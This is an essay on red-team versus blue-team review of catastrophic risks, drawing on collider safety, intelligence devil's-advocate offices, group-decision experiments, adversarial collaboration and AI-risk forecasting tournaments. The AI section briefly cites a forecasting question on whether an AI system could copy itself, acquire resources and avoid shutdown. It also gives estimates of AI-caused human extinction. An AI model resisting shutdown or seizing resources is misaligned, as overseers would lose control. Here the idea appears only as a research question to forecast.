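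Calogero understood that builders of nuclear power plants already followed this procedure "more or less", with the plant's planners organising the blue team and the licensing authority organising the red one. He gives no source for this. If the comparison holds, the red team's organiser can refuse permission in the nuclear case but not in his own proposal.

### An invented exchange

Suppose a blue team puts the chance of disaster from some activity at one in a million. The red team finds a pathway the blue team had not considered. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the pathway is real, and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is. Multiplying the two gives 10 in a million, which is added to the blue team's figure if the pathways do not overlap. The blue team then finds evidence that cuts the 1% to 0.1%.

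| Stage | Chance that the new pathway is real | Risk from the new pathway | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue team's first estimate | not considered | none | 1 in a million |
| Red team's addition | 1% | 10 in a million | 11 in a million |
| After new evidence | 0.1% | 1 in a million | 2 in a million |

The red team's two numbers express different kinds of uncertainty, a distinction Calogero draws for strangelets. The 1% reflects ignorance about whether the pathway is physically possible, and research could in principle change it to 0% or 100%. The one in 1,000 is a matter of chance and would remain even if the physics were fully understood. Research into the pathway could therefore remove the red team's whole addition or raise the total to about 1,000 in a million.

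The teams should agree beforehand what each possible result of that research would mean. If the red team's 1% was reasonable, the evidence could not have been certain to lower it. Suppose the blue team's test had a 95% chance of giving the reassuring result. For the possibilities to average out at 1%, the other result would have had to raise the chance of a real pathway to about 18%, and the total risk to about 180 in a million. If the blue team would have dismissed that result as a fluke, it should not have lowered its estimate after the reassuring one.

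Whether the exchange affects the decision depends on how much risk is acceptable. With a limit of five in a million, the activity passes at first, fails after the red team's objection and passes again after the new evidence. With a limit of one in a billion, it fails at every stage. The final figure is still conditional, in Ord and colleagues' sense, because both teams may have missed something.

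### What the proposal leaves open

Calogero's proposal is only a few sentences long and leaves most of the details that could ruin it to the organisers. US intelligence officials had faced the same problem a generation earlier. After Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, surprising both Israel and the US agencies, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted an automatic challenge to the agencies' agreed views. Marchio cites a prediction in a memo to the agencies' board that December that nobody would object to the idea itself, but that people would disagree about the details.

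The first step is to word the question, which has to specify the harm and the period. The people who want the project approved should not do this alone. If the question is whether a collider could destroy the Earth, neither team has to consider smaller accidents. Calogero noticed that the collider reviews had neglected the possibility that strangelets are stable only up to a certain mass and split when they grow beyond it. An accident would then cause a nuclear explosion but not destroy the planet. However, if the question is whether the collider is "dangerous" and any harm counts, the red team can easily show that it is.

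The blue team's answer has to be just as definite. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a 2023 book on Israel's devil's-advocate office, reports that the office's critics struggled to challenge assessments because analysts often didn't make clear how firmly they held a view, or mixed several arguments together.

Another choice is whether the red team sees the blue team's work before it starts. The US officials disagreed about this as well. Some wanted the critic involved before anyone wrote a draft, and others only afterwards. A critic who starts from the draft will mostly test the steps in it and may miss whatever it left out, but the critic has to read the draft at some point to find its mistakes. The red team can avoid both problems by writing and handing in its own list of ways the activity could go wrong before it reads the blue team's analysis.

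The burden of proof can settle the outcome before the debate begins. Almost any new activity will pass if the red team must show that disaster is likely, because nobody has the evidence, and nothing will pass if the blue team must rule out every conceivable disaster. Calogero warns against making this worse by treating the loss of an argument for safety as evidence of danger, which can happen when an upper limit on the risk, such as one derived from cosmic rays, turns out too weak to reassure anyone.

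A fixed limit on acceptable risk is a better rule than either burden of proof. Calogero suggested taking the yearly chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hits the Earth, about one in 100 million, and dividing it by up to 10,000. He would probably have approved a worthwhile project if its yearly risk of total catastrophe was reliably established to be below one in a trillion. Kent's limit was a thousand times stricter. A project with a risk between the two limits would pass under Calogero's and fail under Kent's, so the organisers should choose a limit before they see the estimates.

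The blue team's main defence is that a scenario needs "too many far-fetched assumptions", a phrase Calogero does not define. Without a definition, the blue team could use it to dismiss anything unfamiliar. Suppose a red team's scenario needs four independent assumptions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true. The probability that all four hold is one in 10,000, which sounds far-fetched. But if disaster would then be certain, the scenario adds 100 in a million to the probability of disaster, ten times as much as the pathway in the invented exchange. It could add far more if the assumptions were not independent and a single surprise in the physics would make all four true. Both teams should therefore have to estimate the probability of each assumption and say which ones depend on each other. Otherwise, the red team could make any activity look dangerous by adding assumptions that nobody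 can disprove.

Calogero is least consistent about who should judge. He wanted assessors with no stake in the experiment, although he admitted that the best-informed experts are often the keenest to see its results. He also wanted the assessment done before so much money had been spent that cancelling the project would be very wasteful. Yet he preferred to leave decisions about CERN's experiments to CERN, which had the largest stake. The nuclear arrangement is better because the licensing authority, which organises the red team and also rules on the dispute, did not design the plant. The authority is not neutral, but its bias is at least towards caution.

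The red team also needs money. Calogero said he would be puzzled and disturbed if spending on risk estimates came to less than a few percent of spending on the experiment. For a machine costing several hundred million dollars, that means roughly ten million, far more than a report by a few physicists would cost.

Ord and colleagues' repeated rounds need a stopping rule, but they do not give one. In the invented exchange, stopping after the red team's turn would leave the estimate at 11 in a million, while stopping one turn later would leave it at 2 in a million. Whoever speaks last has an advantage, and a laboratory with an opening date to meet can usually arrange to speak last. One possible rule is to continue until another round could no longer move the estimate across the agreed limit. If the deadline comes first, the teams can report which step they still disagree on.

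Readers can use that disagreement only if somebody publishes it. Calogero knew that an open debate might alarm the public and lead to bad decisions, but he thought concealment more dangerous, because scientists who mute their disagreements make more mistakes and eventually lose the public's trust. A body that is free to publish can also be shut down. He recalls a French committee on great risks that could choose its own subjects and publish without the government's permission. It looked into plans to run a high-speed railway close to a nuclear power station, and soon afterwards a one-line addition to a budget bill abolished the committee. Calogero suspects that the railway inquiry was the cause, but nobody gave a reason.

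### When the claim is that disaster is likely

An argument that a risk is very high may also be flawed, and the same procedure can test it with the roles reversed. If a report concludes that disaster is nearly certain, the opposing team has to argue for safety, because looking for further dangers would add nothing.

Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, mentions a case where such a team might have helped. A main reason for the US-led invasion of Iraq was the belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, but nobody could substantiate this afterwards. A devil's advocate who imagined even more dangerous Iraqi weapons would have made this error worse.

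A claim of safety has to cover every pathway to disaster, so the opposing team can refute it by finding one that is still open. A claim of danger often depends on a chain of steps that must all happen, and the team can weaken it by showing that one step is less likely than the report says. Suppose disaster requires five steps, and the report gives each a 98% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The total probability is about 90%. If the opposing team shows that one step has only a 50% chance, the total falls to about 46%. If there are several separate chains, the team has to weaken each of them.

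A successful attack on a claim of danger usually proves less than a successful attack on a claim of safety. In this example, the opposing team won the argument but barely affected the decision, because nobody would accept a 46% risk of catastrophe. To show that the activity is acceptable, the team would have to make a positive case that the risk is very low, and another red team would have to test that case.

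### One critic or a standing office

Assigning one person to disagree takes much less effort than setting up a second team. In January 1974, Colby's deputy, General Daniel Graham, had a member of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of the agencies' China specialists. He also suggested adding an invented dissent, clearly labelled as artificial, in an annex to estimates that passed unanimously every year.

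The managers Colby's staff interviewed that year mostly disliked making this permanent. Some said that a person known to be playing a role drifts towards increasingly extreme positions. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do, other than worry, with a dissent that the agencies themselves had no reason to believe. Several would accept a devil's advocate where the consequences would be very serious if the minority view proved right, as is usually the case with catastrophic risks. The staff observed that the versions managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have any effect. The agencies adopted none of the versions.

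Israel set up a permanent office within its military intelligence directorate, which produces the country's main intelligence assessments. The office is known as Ipcha Mistabra, a phrase from Jewish tradition for the opposite view. Kuperwasser, who headed the directorate's research division until 2006, says the office was staffed by very experienced officers whom the analysts respected. They wrote papers arguing against the research departments' conclusions, and others about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Their memos went straight to the head of military intelligence and all major decision-makers. Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo, but analysts rarely did. Kuperwasser suggests this may be because the official assessment already included their views.

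An office like this can build knowledge and contacts that a critic appointed for one meeting lacks. But according to the book that INSS reviews, constant criticism strains relations with the analysts, who may then leave the critics out of discussions they need to follow. The book also says the office works best when the head of military intelligence trusts the office's chief.

By 2023 the office was weak. Bar (2024) writes in *7 October* that it had fewer officers and a lower-ranking commander than before, and had lost its relevance. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, put its staff at one civilian and a few reservists.

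It still produced a warning. Israeli commanders and politicians believed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, wanted calm. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report that the head of the office challenged this belief four times in the weeks before the attack of 7 October. He wrote papers on 21 and 26 September, gave a speech on the 26th and spoke to the head of military intelligence on the 27th. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He said both papers went to all decision-makers in the army and the government.

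That account comes from a letter he wrote in December, after the attack. The warning also seems to have been less specific than it looks in hindsight. According to the headline of one Israeli report, which Hanauer and Connell cite, he said he imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", which is much less than the invasion that followed.

The office had already been right in 2006, when it argued that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had Iranian anti-ship missiles, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devils advocacy and cyber security*. Naval intelligence denied it, a warship off Lebanon left its missile defences switched off, and a missile killed four people on board. These two correct warnings do not show that the office was a good forecaster, because an office whose job is to disagree will sometimes be right, and its false alarms attract no attention.

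The same fact makes its warnings easy to ignore. Suppose that such an office issues a warning in 90% of the months before an attack, but also in 80% of quiet months. A reader who puts the chance of an attack at 5% should then raise that estimate only to 5.6% after a warning. If the office warned in only 10% of quiet months, a warning should raise the estimate to 32%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a reader cannot rely on the mere existence of an assigned dissent and has to judge its argument, which a busy minister may not do.

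The book that INSS reviews proposes a less demanding test, under which the office succeeds if it makes analysts compete over how to interpret events, even if its own view proves wrong. This test is reasonable for everyday intelligence work but too weak for catastrophic risks, because better-argued assessments are of no use if the mistaken one still guides the decision. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, counts groupthink among the patterns of 1973 that returned in 2023, after Israel had studied that failure for decades.

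Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger staff would have helped, because the leaders were unwilling to be persuaded. If the officer's account is right, his papers reached the people who mattered, but nobody was obliged to answer them. In Calogero's procedure the blue team has to deal with the red team's case, and a nuclear licensing authority can withhold the licence until that happens, whereas the Israeli office could only write another memo. No senior Israeli commander is known to have asked for an analysis that questioned the prevailing view of Gaza until the early hours of 7 October, when the army's chief of staff did.

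## What experiments show about assigned critics and paired opponents

Experiments can compare how groups with and without a critic handle the same problem. That comparison isn't available for Israel's intelligence assessments, since nobody can say how they would have turned out without an office of devil's advocates. Most experiments have given invented problems to students or managers, and the findings depend heavily on what the experimenters chose to measure.

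### Managers, critics and opposed plans

In the 1980s, management researchers compared three ways for a group to reach a decision. In devil's advocacy, some members attack the proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, they also put forward a rival plan. In the consensus approach, the members discuss the matter until they agree.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, compared the three approaches in groups of fast-rising middle managers. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made better decisions than consensus groups. Their members also reconsidered their own assumptions more, but were less willing to accept their group's decision. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, add that recommendations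 from groups using either conflict method were significantly better than the average of their individual members' recommendations, while those from consensus groups were not.

It is less clear which form of conflict works better. Schweiger and colleagues found no difference. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a planning task. They found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than opposed plans but took longer, contrary to what Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan reported in 1986.

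These studies used ratings to judge which plans were better, because a strategic plan has no correct answer to compare it with. A plan that has been through an hour of objections may look more thorough without being better. Other researchers had used tasks in which people learn to predict an outcome from several unreliable cues, so that their accuracy can be scored. Schweiger and Finger (1984) described the findings from those tasks as equivocal, and their own results suggested that the order of presentation could affect the outcome.

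Reviews of this research, including one by Charles Schwenk in 1990, concluded that artificial dissent raises the quality of group decisions. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, accept this but point out that the techniques also give the discussion a structure, which may be what helps. For safety reviews, the most relevant comparison is with expert advice that nobody is assigned to oppose. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that in past research both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry outperformed such advice.

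In a student thesis, *Implications of an Assigned Devil's Advocate Role in a Negotiations Context*, Kasi (2018) put 148 people into groups of four for an exercise about surviving at sea. Groups with an assigned devil's advocate gave more accurate answers but felt less cohesive. The study had only 37 groups, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

### Role-played and sincere dissent

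The psychologist Charlan Nemeth suspected that people discount a critic who is only playing a part. She describes two experiments on this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. Participants read pre-programmed messages that they believed came from the other members. In some groups, one of these apparent members argued for a much larger sum. The wording was always the same, but some participants believed this was the member's real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked for it.

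Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the view they already held. This is the opposite of what the technique is meant to do.

In the second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate during eight rounds of discussion about a management problem. The group knew that one devil's advocate agreed with the assigned position and that another disagreed with it, but did not know the third's opinion. All four typed the same script. Participants who had faced the sincere dissenter later proposed more and better solutions than the other participants. The devil's advocate known to agree with the assigned position did no better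 than the other two.

Neither experiment measured whether anyone reached the right answer. More solutions are useful when a group is short of ideas, but balanced thinking does not improve a judgement that was already correct. Nemeth and colleagues also scripted the critic's arguments. This isolated the effect of the critic's role on listeners but left out the search for faults, which is most of a red team's work. An assigned critic might find as many errors as a sincere one and still have more trouble getting people to take those errors seriously.

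Being assigned a side can also bias the person who argues it. In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues randomly assigned students to one side of a legal dispute. After half an hour's preparation, the students tended to overestimate the strength of their own side's case. Asking them to write down its weaknesses removed the bias. Red and blue teams could each list the weaknesses of their own case before they exchange estimates.

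Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared real and assigned disagreement among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the outset and others did not, and some of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how strongly the groups favoured seeking information that supported their preferred option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did.

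### A problem with a right answer

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues also wanted to know whether disagreement makes groups more accurate, so they designed a problem with a correct solution. Groups of three students had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. Each student saw only some of these points, with three good and three bad for the best candidate and four good and two bad for each of the others. A group could find the right candidate only by combining what its members knew.

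The experimenters formed groups according to which candidate each member had privately preferred. Of the 28 groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate, two (7%) chose the right one. Of the 46 groups whose members disagreed but were all wrong, 12 (26%) did. Of the 42 groups in which one member had preferred the right candidate from the start, 26 (62%) chose correctly. All 19 groups that had the full information from the beginning chose correctly.

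Disagreement therefore helped even when everyone was wrong, apparently because it kept people talking. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% in groups that agreed. But the difference between 7% and 26% only just reached statistical significance, and the experimenters could not assign students to groups entirely at random. Most groups that disagreed but had no member who was right still chose the wrong candidate. Having a member who was right helped more, but an organiser cannot guarantee that without knowing the answer. Including people who hold different views for different reasons can only make it more likely.

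### Five critics and one study

In the Red Team Challenge of 2020, critics came up with their own arguments. Daniël Lakens, a psychologist in Eindhoven, and his colleagues invited researchers to look for faults in a study by Nicholas Coles on whether smiling makes people happier. According to Cursor's *Successful test with ‘red team’ for criticism on research plan*, 22 people applied, and the organisers drew five at random, with expertise ranging from statistics to theory. Each received $200, and a further $660 went to charity for the errors they found.

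The five spent an average of 12 hours each and suggested 107 improvements. An independent arbiter, Ruben Arslan, judged that six of these concerned critical errors. One was that the people instructing the participants knew the purpose of the study, which can influence the results. Coles ran an additional study to deal with the criticisms. Lakens would prefer to use red teams before researchers collect their data, but the organisers chose a completed study because a new one would have cost too much for a trial.

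Finding six critical errors in about 60 hours is a good result, but nobody gave the same study to five ordinary peer reviewers for comparison. The result also shows that a red team's output needs a lot of sorting, since about 94% of the suggestions were not critical. A panel defending its report could answer the easy ones and claim to have dealt with most of the criticism, though an arbiter whom neither side controls makes that harder.

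The count also doesn't show how many critical errors the five missed. If critics work separately, organisers can estimate the number missed from the overlap between their lists. Suppose one critic finds four serious errors and another finds three, two of which are on the first critic's list. The second critic caught half of the first one's errors, so her three are probably about half of the total. That suggests six errors, of which the two critics have found five. The estimate will be too low if some errors, such as shared ones, are harder for everyone to see.

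### Opponents who design the test together

In adversarial collaboration, a term from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the critics actually disagree with each other, which avoids the problem that Nemeth found. Each side must first describe the other's view in a way the other accepts as fair. Before collecting any evidence, the two sides then agree, often with a neutral umpire, on what evidence would change each side's view.

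Ceci, Clark, Jussim and Williams argued for this method in *Teams of Rivals* (*American Scientist*, 2025). Many scientists now publish their plans and data so that others can catch them adjusting an analysis to suit the result. The four argue that this is not enough, because a team whose members all think alike can openly publish a plan that favours its own theory. Opponents have a motive to insist on a test the theory might fail. The four compare the method to the technology industry's use of red teams.

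The philosopher Deborah Mayo agreed in *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations (i)* (2025). The case for rival teams draws on her idea of severe testing, which holds that a claim has good evidence only if it has passed a test that would probably have exposed its flaws. If a safety test passes 99% of safe designs and 90% of dangerous ones, a pass slightly favors the claim that a design is safe, but the test had only a 10% chance of catching a dangerous one. Selective reporting weakens the evidence further. A team that tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of looking reassuring by luck, has a 64% chance of getting at least one reassuring result.

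Mayo also wants to apply the method to disputes about statistics itself, and invited three critics with a rival view of evidence to work with her. She thinks the exercise would show people who rely on research how easily a conclusion changes with the statistical method, which readers of safety reviews also need to know. She does not expect agreement to be the main benefit.

In a recent example, Bowes and colleagues (2025) tested three rival hypotheses about whether conservatives, or people at both political extremes, are worse at changing their beliefs in response to evidence. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry* reports two studies with 6,181 Americans, and its subtitle gives the outcome as "The Answer Depends on the Question".

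Such results seem to be typical. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, and 29, from 13 projects, replied. About 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. One scholar said that people rarely change their minds and "just open them a little wider". Nobody said the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not moved far enough.

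Most of the 29 rated the work as better than their other research, and 27 would do it again. But they were rating their own work, and all of them came from projects that had been published or were close to it. Clark also co-wrote *Teams of Rivals*. The arbiters' observations may be more informative, because the arbiters could see what each team would have done alone. They reported that the teams' choices could have led to confident and contradictory findings.

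Requiring everyone's consent also has a drawback. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may concern only a side issue. The problem is harder in disputes about catastrophe because nobody can run the decisive experiment, so opponents have to look for earlier signs about which they make different predictions.

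### Forecasters who disagreed about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with catastrophic-risk claims in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of short-range prediction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months neither group had changed the other's views much. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

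Some readers thought that the participants had not engaged with each other enough, or that the superforecasters had never heard the case for AI risk made well. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It paired 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, with 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. The sceptics had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The organisers expected the concerned group to give more than a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, which they defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

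The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent 31. The two groups debated on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if the tone became hostile. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates the most. The table gives the median answers.

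| Question | Sceptics | Concerned group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
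| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap in the main estimate shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, but debate may explain little of that change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, and regulators were starting to react. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one corrected typing error. The project had no comparison group that followed the news for two months without debating.

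Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written. However, some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

The two groups also did not disagree mainly about the next few years. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

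Part of the reason is arithmetical. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that raises it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. A sceptic can therefore be open-minded and still expect to end up close to where he began. The concerned group faces a similar constraint. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person whose estimate is 25% and would drop to 6.2% if an event she considers 20% likely happened. If the event doesn't happen, her estimate has to rise to 29.7%.

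The remaining disagreements were about how to reason from little evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that anything could kill every human by 2100. They gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that many species died out after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust such arguments. Both groups said it would strongly influence them if their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change among trusted peers would signal new evidence, but it could also keep two groups in disagreement if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first.

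### How the near-term forecasts fared

Some of the tournament's shorter-range predictions can now be checked. The superforecasters' median date for an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three tests of language models. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

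The experts were thus less wrong about AI, but this doesn't settle who was right about the danger. Over all 38 questions that had come due, on subjects from AI to climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. The more accurate forecasters were no more likely than others to hold any particular view of long-term risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The sceptics' expectation of slow change therefore worked well for most subjects in the tournament, but badly for AI.

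Faster progress counts against the sceptics' view that AI would take until 2450 to become the main force in the world. But both groups had already expected very capable AI by 2100. They also disagreed about whether it would come to have dangerous goals and whether people would respond in time, and an Olympiad medal is little evidence on either question.

### From these experiments to expert panels

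The student groups could solve their problem because each group's three members together had all the facts. A panel on an extreme risk may lack a fact that nobody has discovered yet, and discussion cannot supply it. The students also had no reputation to protect and would have no further dealings with the airline. Experts reviewing their own field have more to lose by changing their minds, and the survey of adversarial collaborations between working scientists suggests that they seldom admit defeat.

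Nemeth's finding about assigned critics probably matters less to a panel of physicists than to a jury. People discussing compensation have to judge how seriously to take an opinion, while physicists can check a technical objection no matter who makes it. Kent was openly playing devil's advocate, but his point about gold collisions on the Moon holds whether or not he was worried about strangelets. A critic's sincerity probably matters more when the dispute is about which assumptions are plausible, because readers then have to rely more on the critic's judgement.

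The AI project comes closest to a real review of a catastrophic risk, but it had only 22 participants, whom the organisers had chosen because they disagreed. Its results suggest that opposing teams' estimates should not be expected to converge when the teams disagree about how to reason rather than about a step in a derivation. The collider reviews produced more agreement because Kent and Wagner could point to a particular assumption about how long strangelets last, and the Brookhaven panel accepted the correction within months.

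Two teams that fail to agree may still give a decision-maker enough information to act on. Even the sceptics' final estimate of 0.12% by 2100, averaged over 77 years, is about one in 64,000 per year, some 16 million times Calogero's limit of one in a trillion. Several sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity justified the same policies as a 25% chance. Anyone who applies a limit as strict as Calogero's to AI need not decide which group is right. That question matters more to someone who would accept a larger risk in return for the benefits of AI.

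## How a panel's members and instructions can decide its answer in advance

Unlike the researchers who ran these experiments, who had nothing to gain from a group's choosing one airline pilot over another, officials who commission a safety review often care about the result. They can settle it in advance without falsifying anything. They can choose members whose views they already know, word the task so that it presupposes the answer, rely on people who would benefit from a particular finding, or ask so late that nobody can act on bad news.

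The simplest way to decide a panel's answer in advance is to choose its members. Suppose that 90% of the specialists in a field hold one view of a danger and 10% hold another. If an organiser drew five specialists at random, all five would come from the minority about once in 100,000 draws. A panel made up entirely of that minority is therefore almost certainly a deliberate choice, and its members' agreement adds nothing to what the organiser knew when inviting them. Their arguments may still be good, but readers have to judge those separately.

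The wording of a panel's instructions matters because members asked to show that something is safe can stop once they have a presentable argument, but if they are asked to find out whether it is safe, they must keep looking for anything that might defeat that argument.

A stake in the outcome is harder to deal with because the best-informed experts often have one, as Calogero admitted. Excluding them removes knowledge along with bias. He also noticed that people judge their own field differently from someone else's. Some particle physicists he spoke to dismissed the dangers of colliders with jokes and wanted the matter left to them, but insisted that biologists who manipulate genes needed oversight because the dangers there were real.

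Calogero asked whether risk assessment gets even a few percent of what the experiment costs. A laboratory usually controls both budgets, so it can limit what an assessment finds by paying for very little of it. Calogero didn't know the actual share, and conceded that as a theorist he might be biased in favour of more calculation.

Brookhaven asked for its review only about three months before it celebrated the collider's commissioning, which Calogero thought "perhaps a bit late in the game". Lateness matters even to someone who rightly ignores money already spent. Suppose that a machine costs $500 million and its results are worth $600 million. Before construction starts, an expected loss from accidents of just over $100 million makes it a bad investment. Once the builders have spent $490 million, finishing costs only another $10 million, so the expected loss has to exceed $590 million before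 stopping makes sense, even though the danger is the same. A fixed limit on acceptable risk, such as Calogero's, does not rise as money is spent.

### Team B

In 1975 a board that advised President Ford on intelligence asked Colby, the director of central intelligence, to let outsiders prepare a rival to the agencies' estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. Colby refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Three groups of outsiders, together known as Team B, worked from the same secret evidence as the official analysts. One group studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, and the third studied Soviet aims. The later controversy was mostly about the third group.

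Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired the group. The members included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, and General Graham, who two years earlier had arranged for a devil's advocate at the China specialists' meeting. The group acknowledged in its report that the organisers had picked people known for a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the agencies held. It concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. In its view, the agencies had missed this because they concentrated on counting weapons and assumed that Soviet planners thought like American ones.

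Several of the group's specific warnings were wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that the navy might have deployed one already. No evidence could have refuted this reasoning. Some official estimates were also too high. In 1983 the CIA decided that Soviet military spending had grown by about 2% a year since 1976, roughly half its earlier figure. On that question, the agencies needed a critic who thought their estimates were too high.

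Pipes later replied that nobody had asked his group for a balanced estimate. Its task was to see whether the same evidence would support a more alarming reading, which was sensible because the agencies had underestimated the growth of Soviet missile forces in the 1960s. This is a fair defence of a red team, but the whole exercise also needed either a neutral judge to weigh the group's case against the official analysts' answer or another group to argue that the estimates were too high. Bush arranged neither, and the group's conclusions reached the newspapers in December 1976, shortly before a new president took office. The Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 1978 that the choice of members had predetermined what the group on Soviet aims would find.

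### The Nimrod safety case

Team B's organisers picked people who expected to find danger, whereas people who expected to find none wrote the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted the Nimrod's by 2005. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had probably reached a hot pipe.

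The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he reported in October 2009. The ministry's project team had hired BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, to write the safety case, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, so the work became a matter of documenting what they already believed. When BAE handed over the safety case, more than 40% of the hazards it listed were still open, meaning that nobody had shown them to be under control, and about 30% were unclassified. BAE did not tell its customer this and gave the impression that the work was finished.

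The record of safe flying was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The RAF added in-flight refuelling only in the 1980s, so flights before then were no evidence about the risk of a fire that started this way. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

QinetiQ could have caught the failure, but it never clarified its role. It did not read BAE's reports or check how BAE had rated the hazards. It sent a poorly briefed employee to the meeting that decided whether to accept the work, and later approved the work. A rule against conflicts of interest would probably not have helped, because QinetiQ had not designed the aircraft and was not defending its own analysis. A red team told to find a way for the Nimrod to catch fire would at least have had to read the reports.

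### The climate red team

On 20 April 2017 the physicist Steven Koonin proposed in the *Wall Street Journal* that the US government have a red team of climate sceptics write a critique of an official climate science assessment and a blue team defend it. *Pseudo-Science and Bad Law*, by the law professors Parenteau and Orford, traces what became of the idea. Both strongly oppose what it led to.

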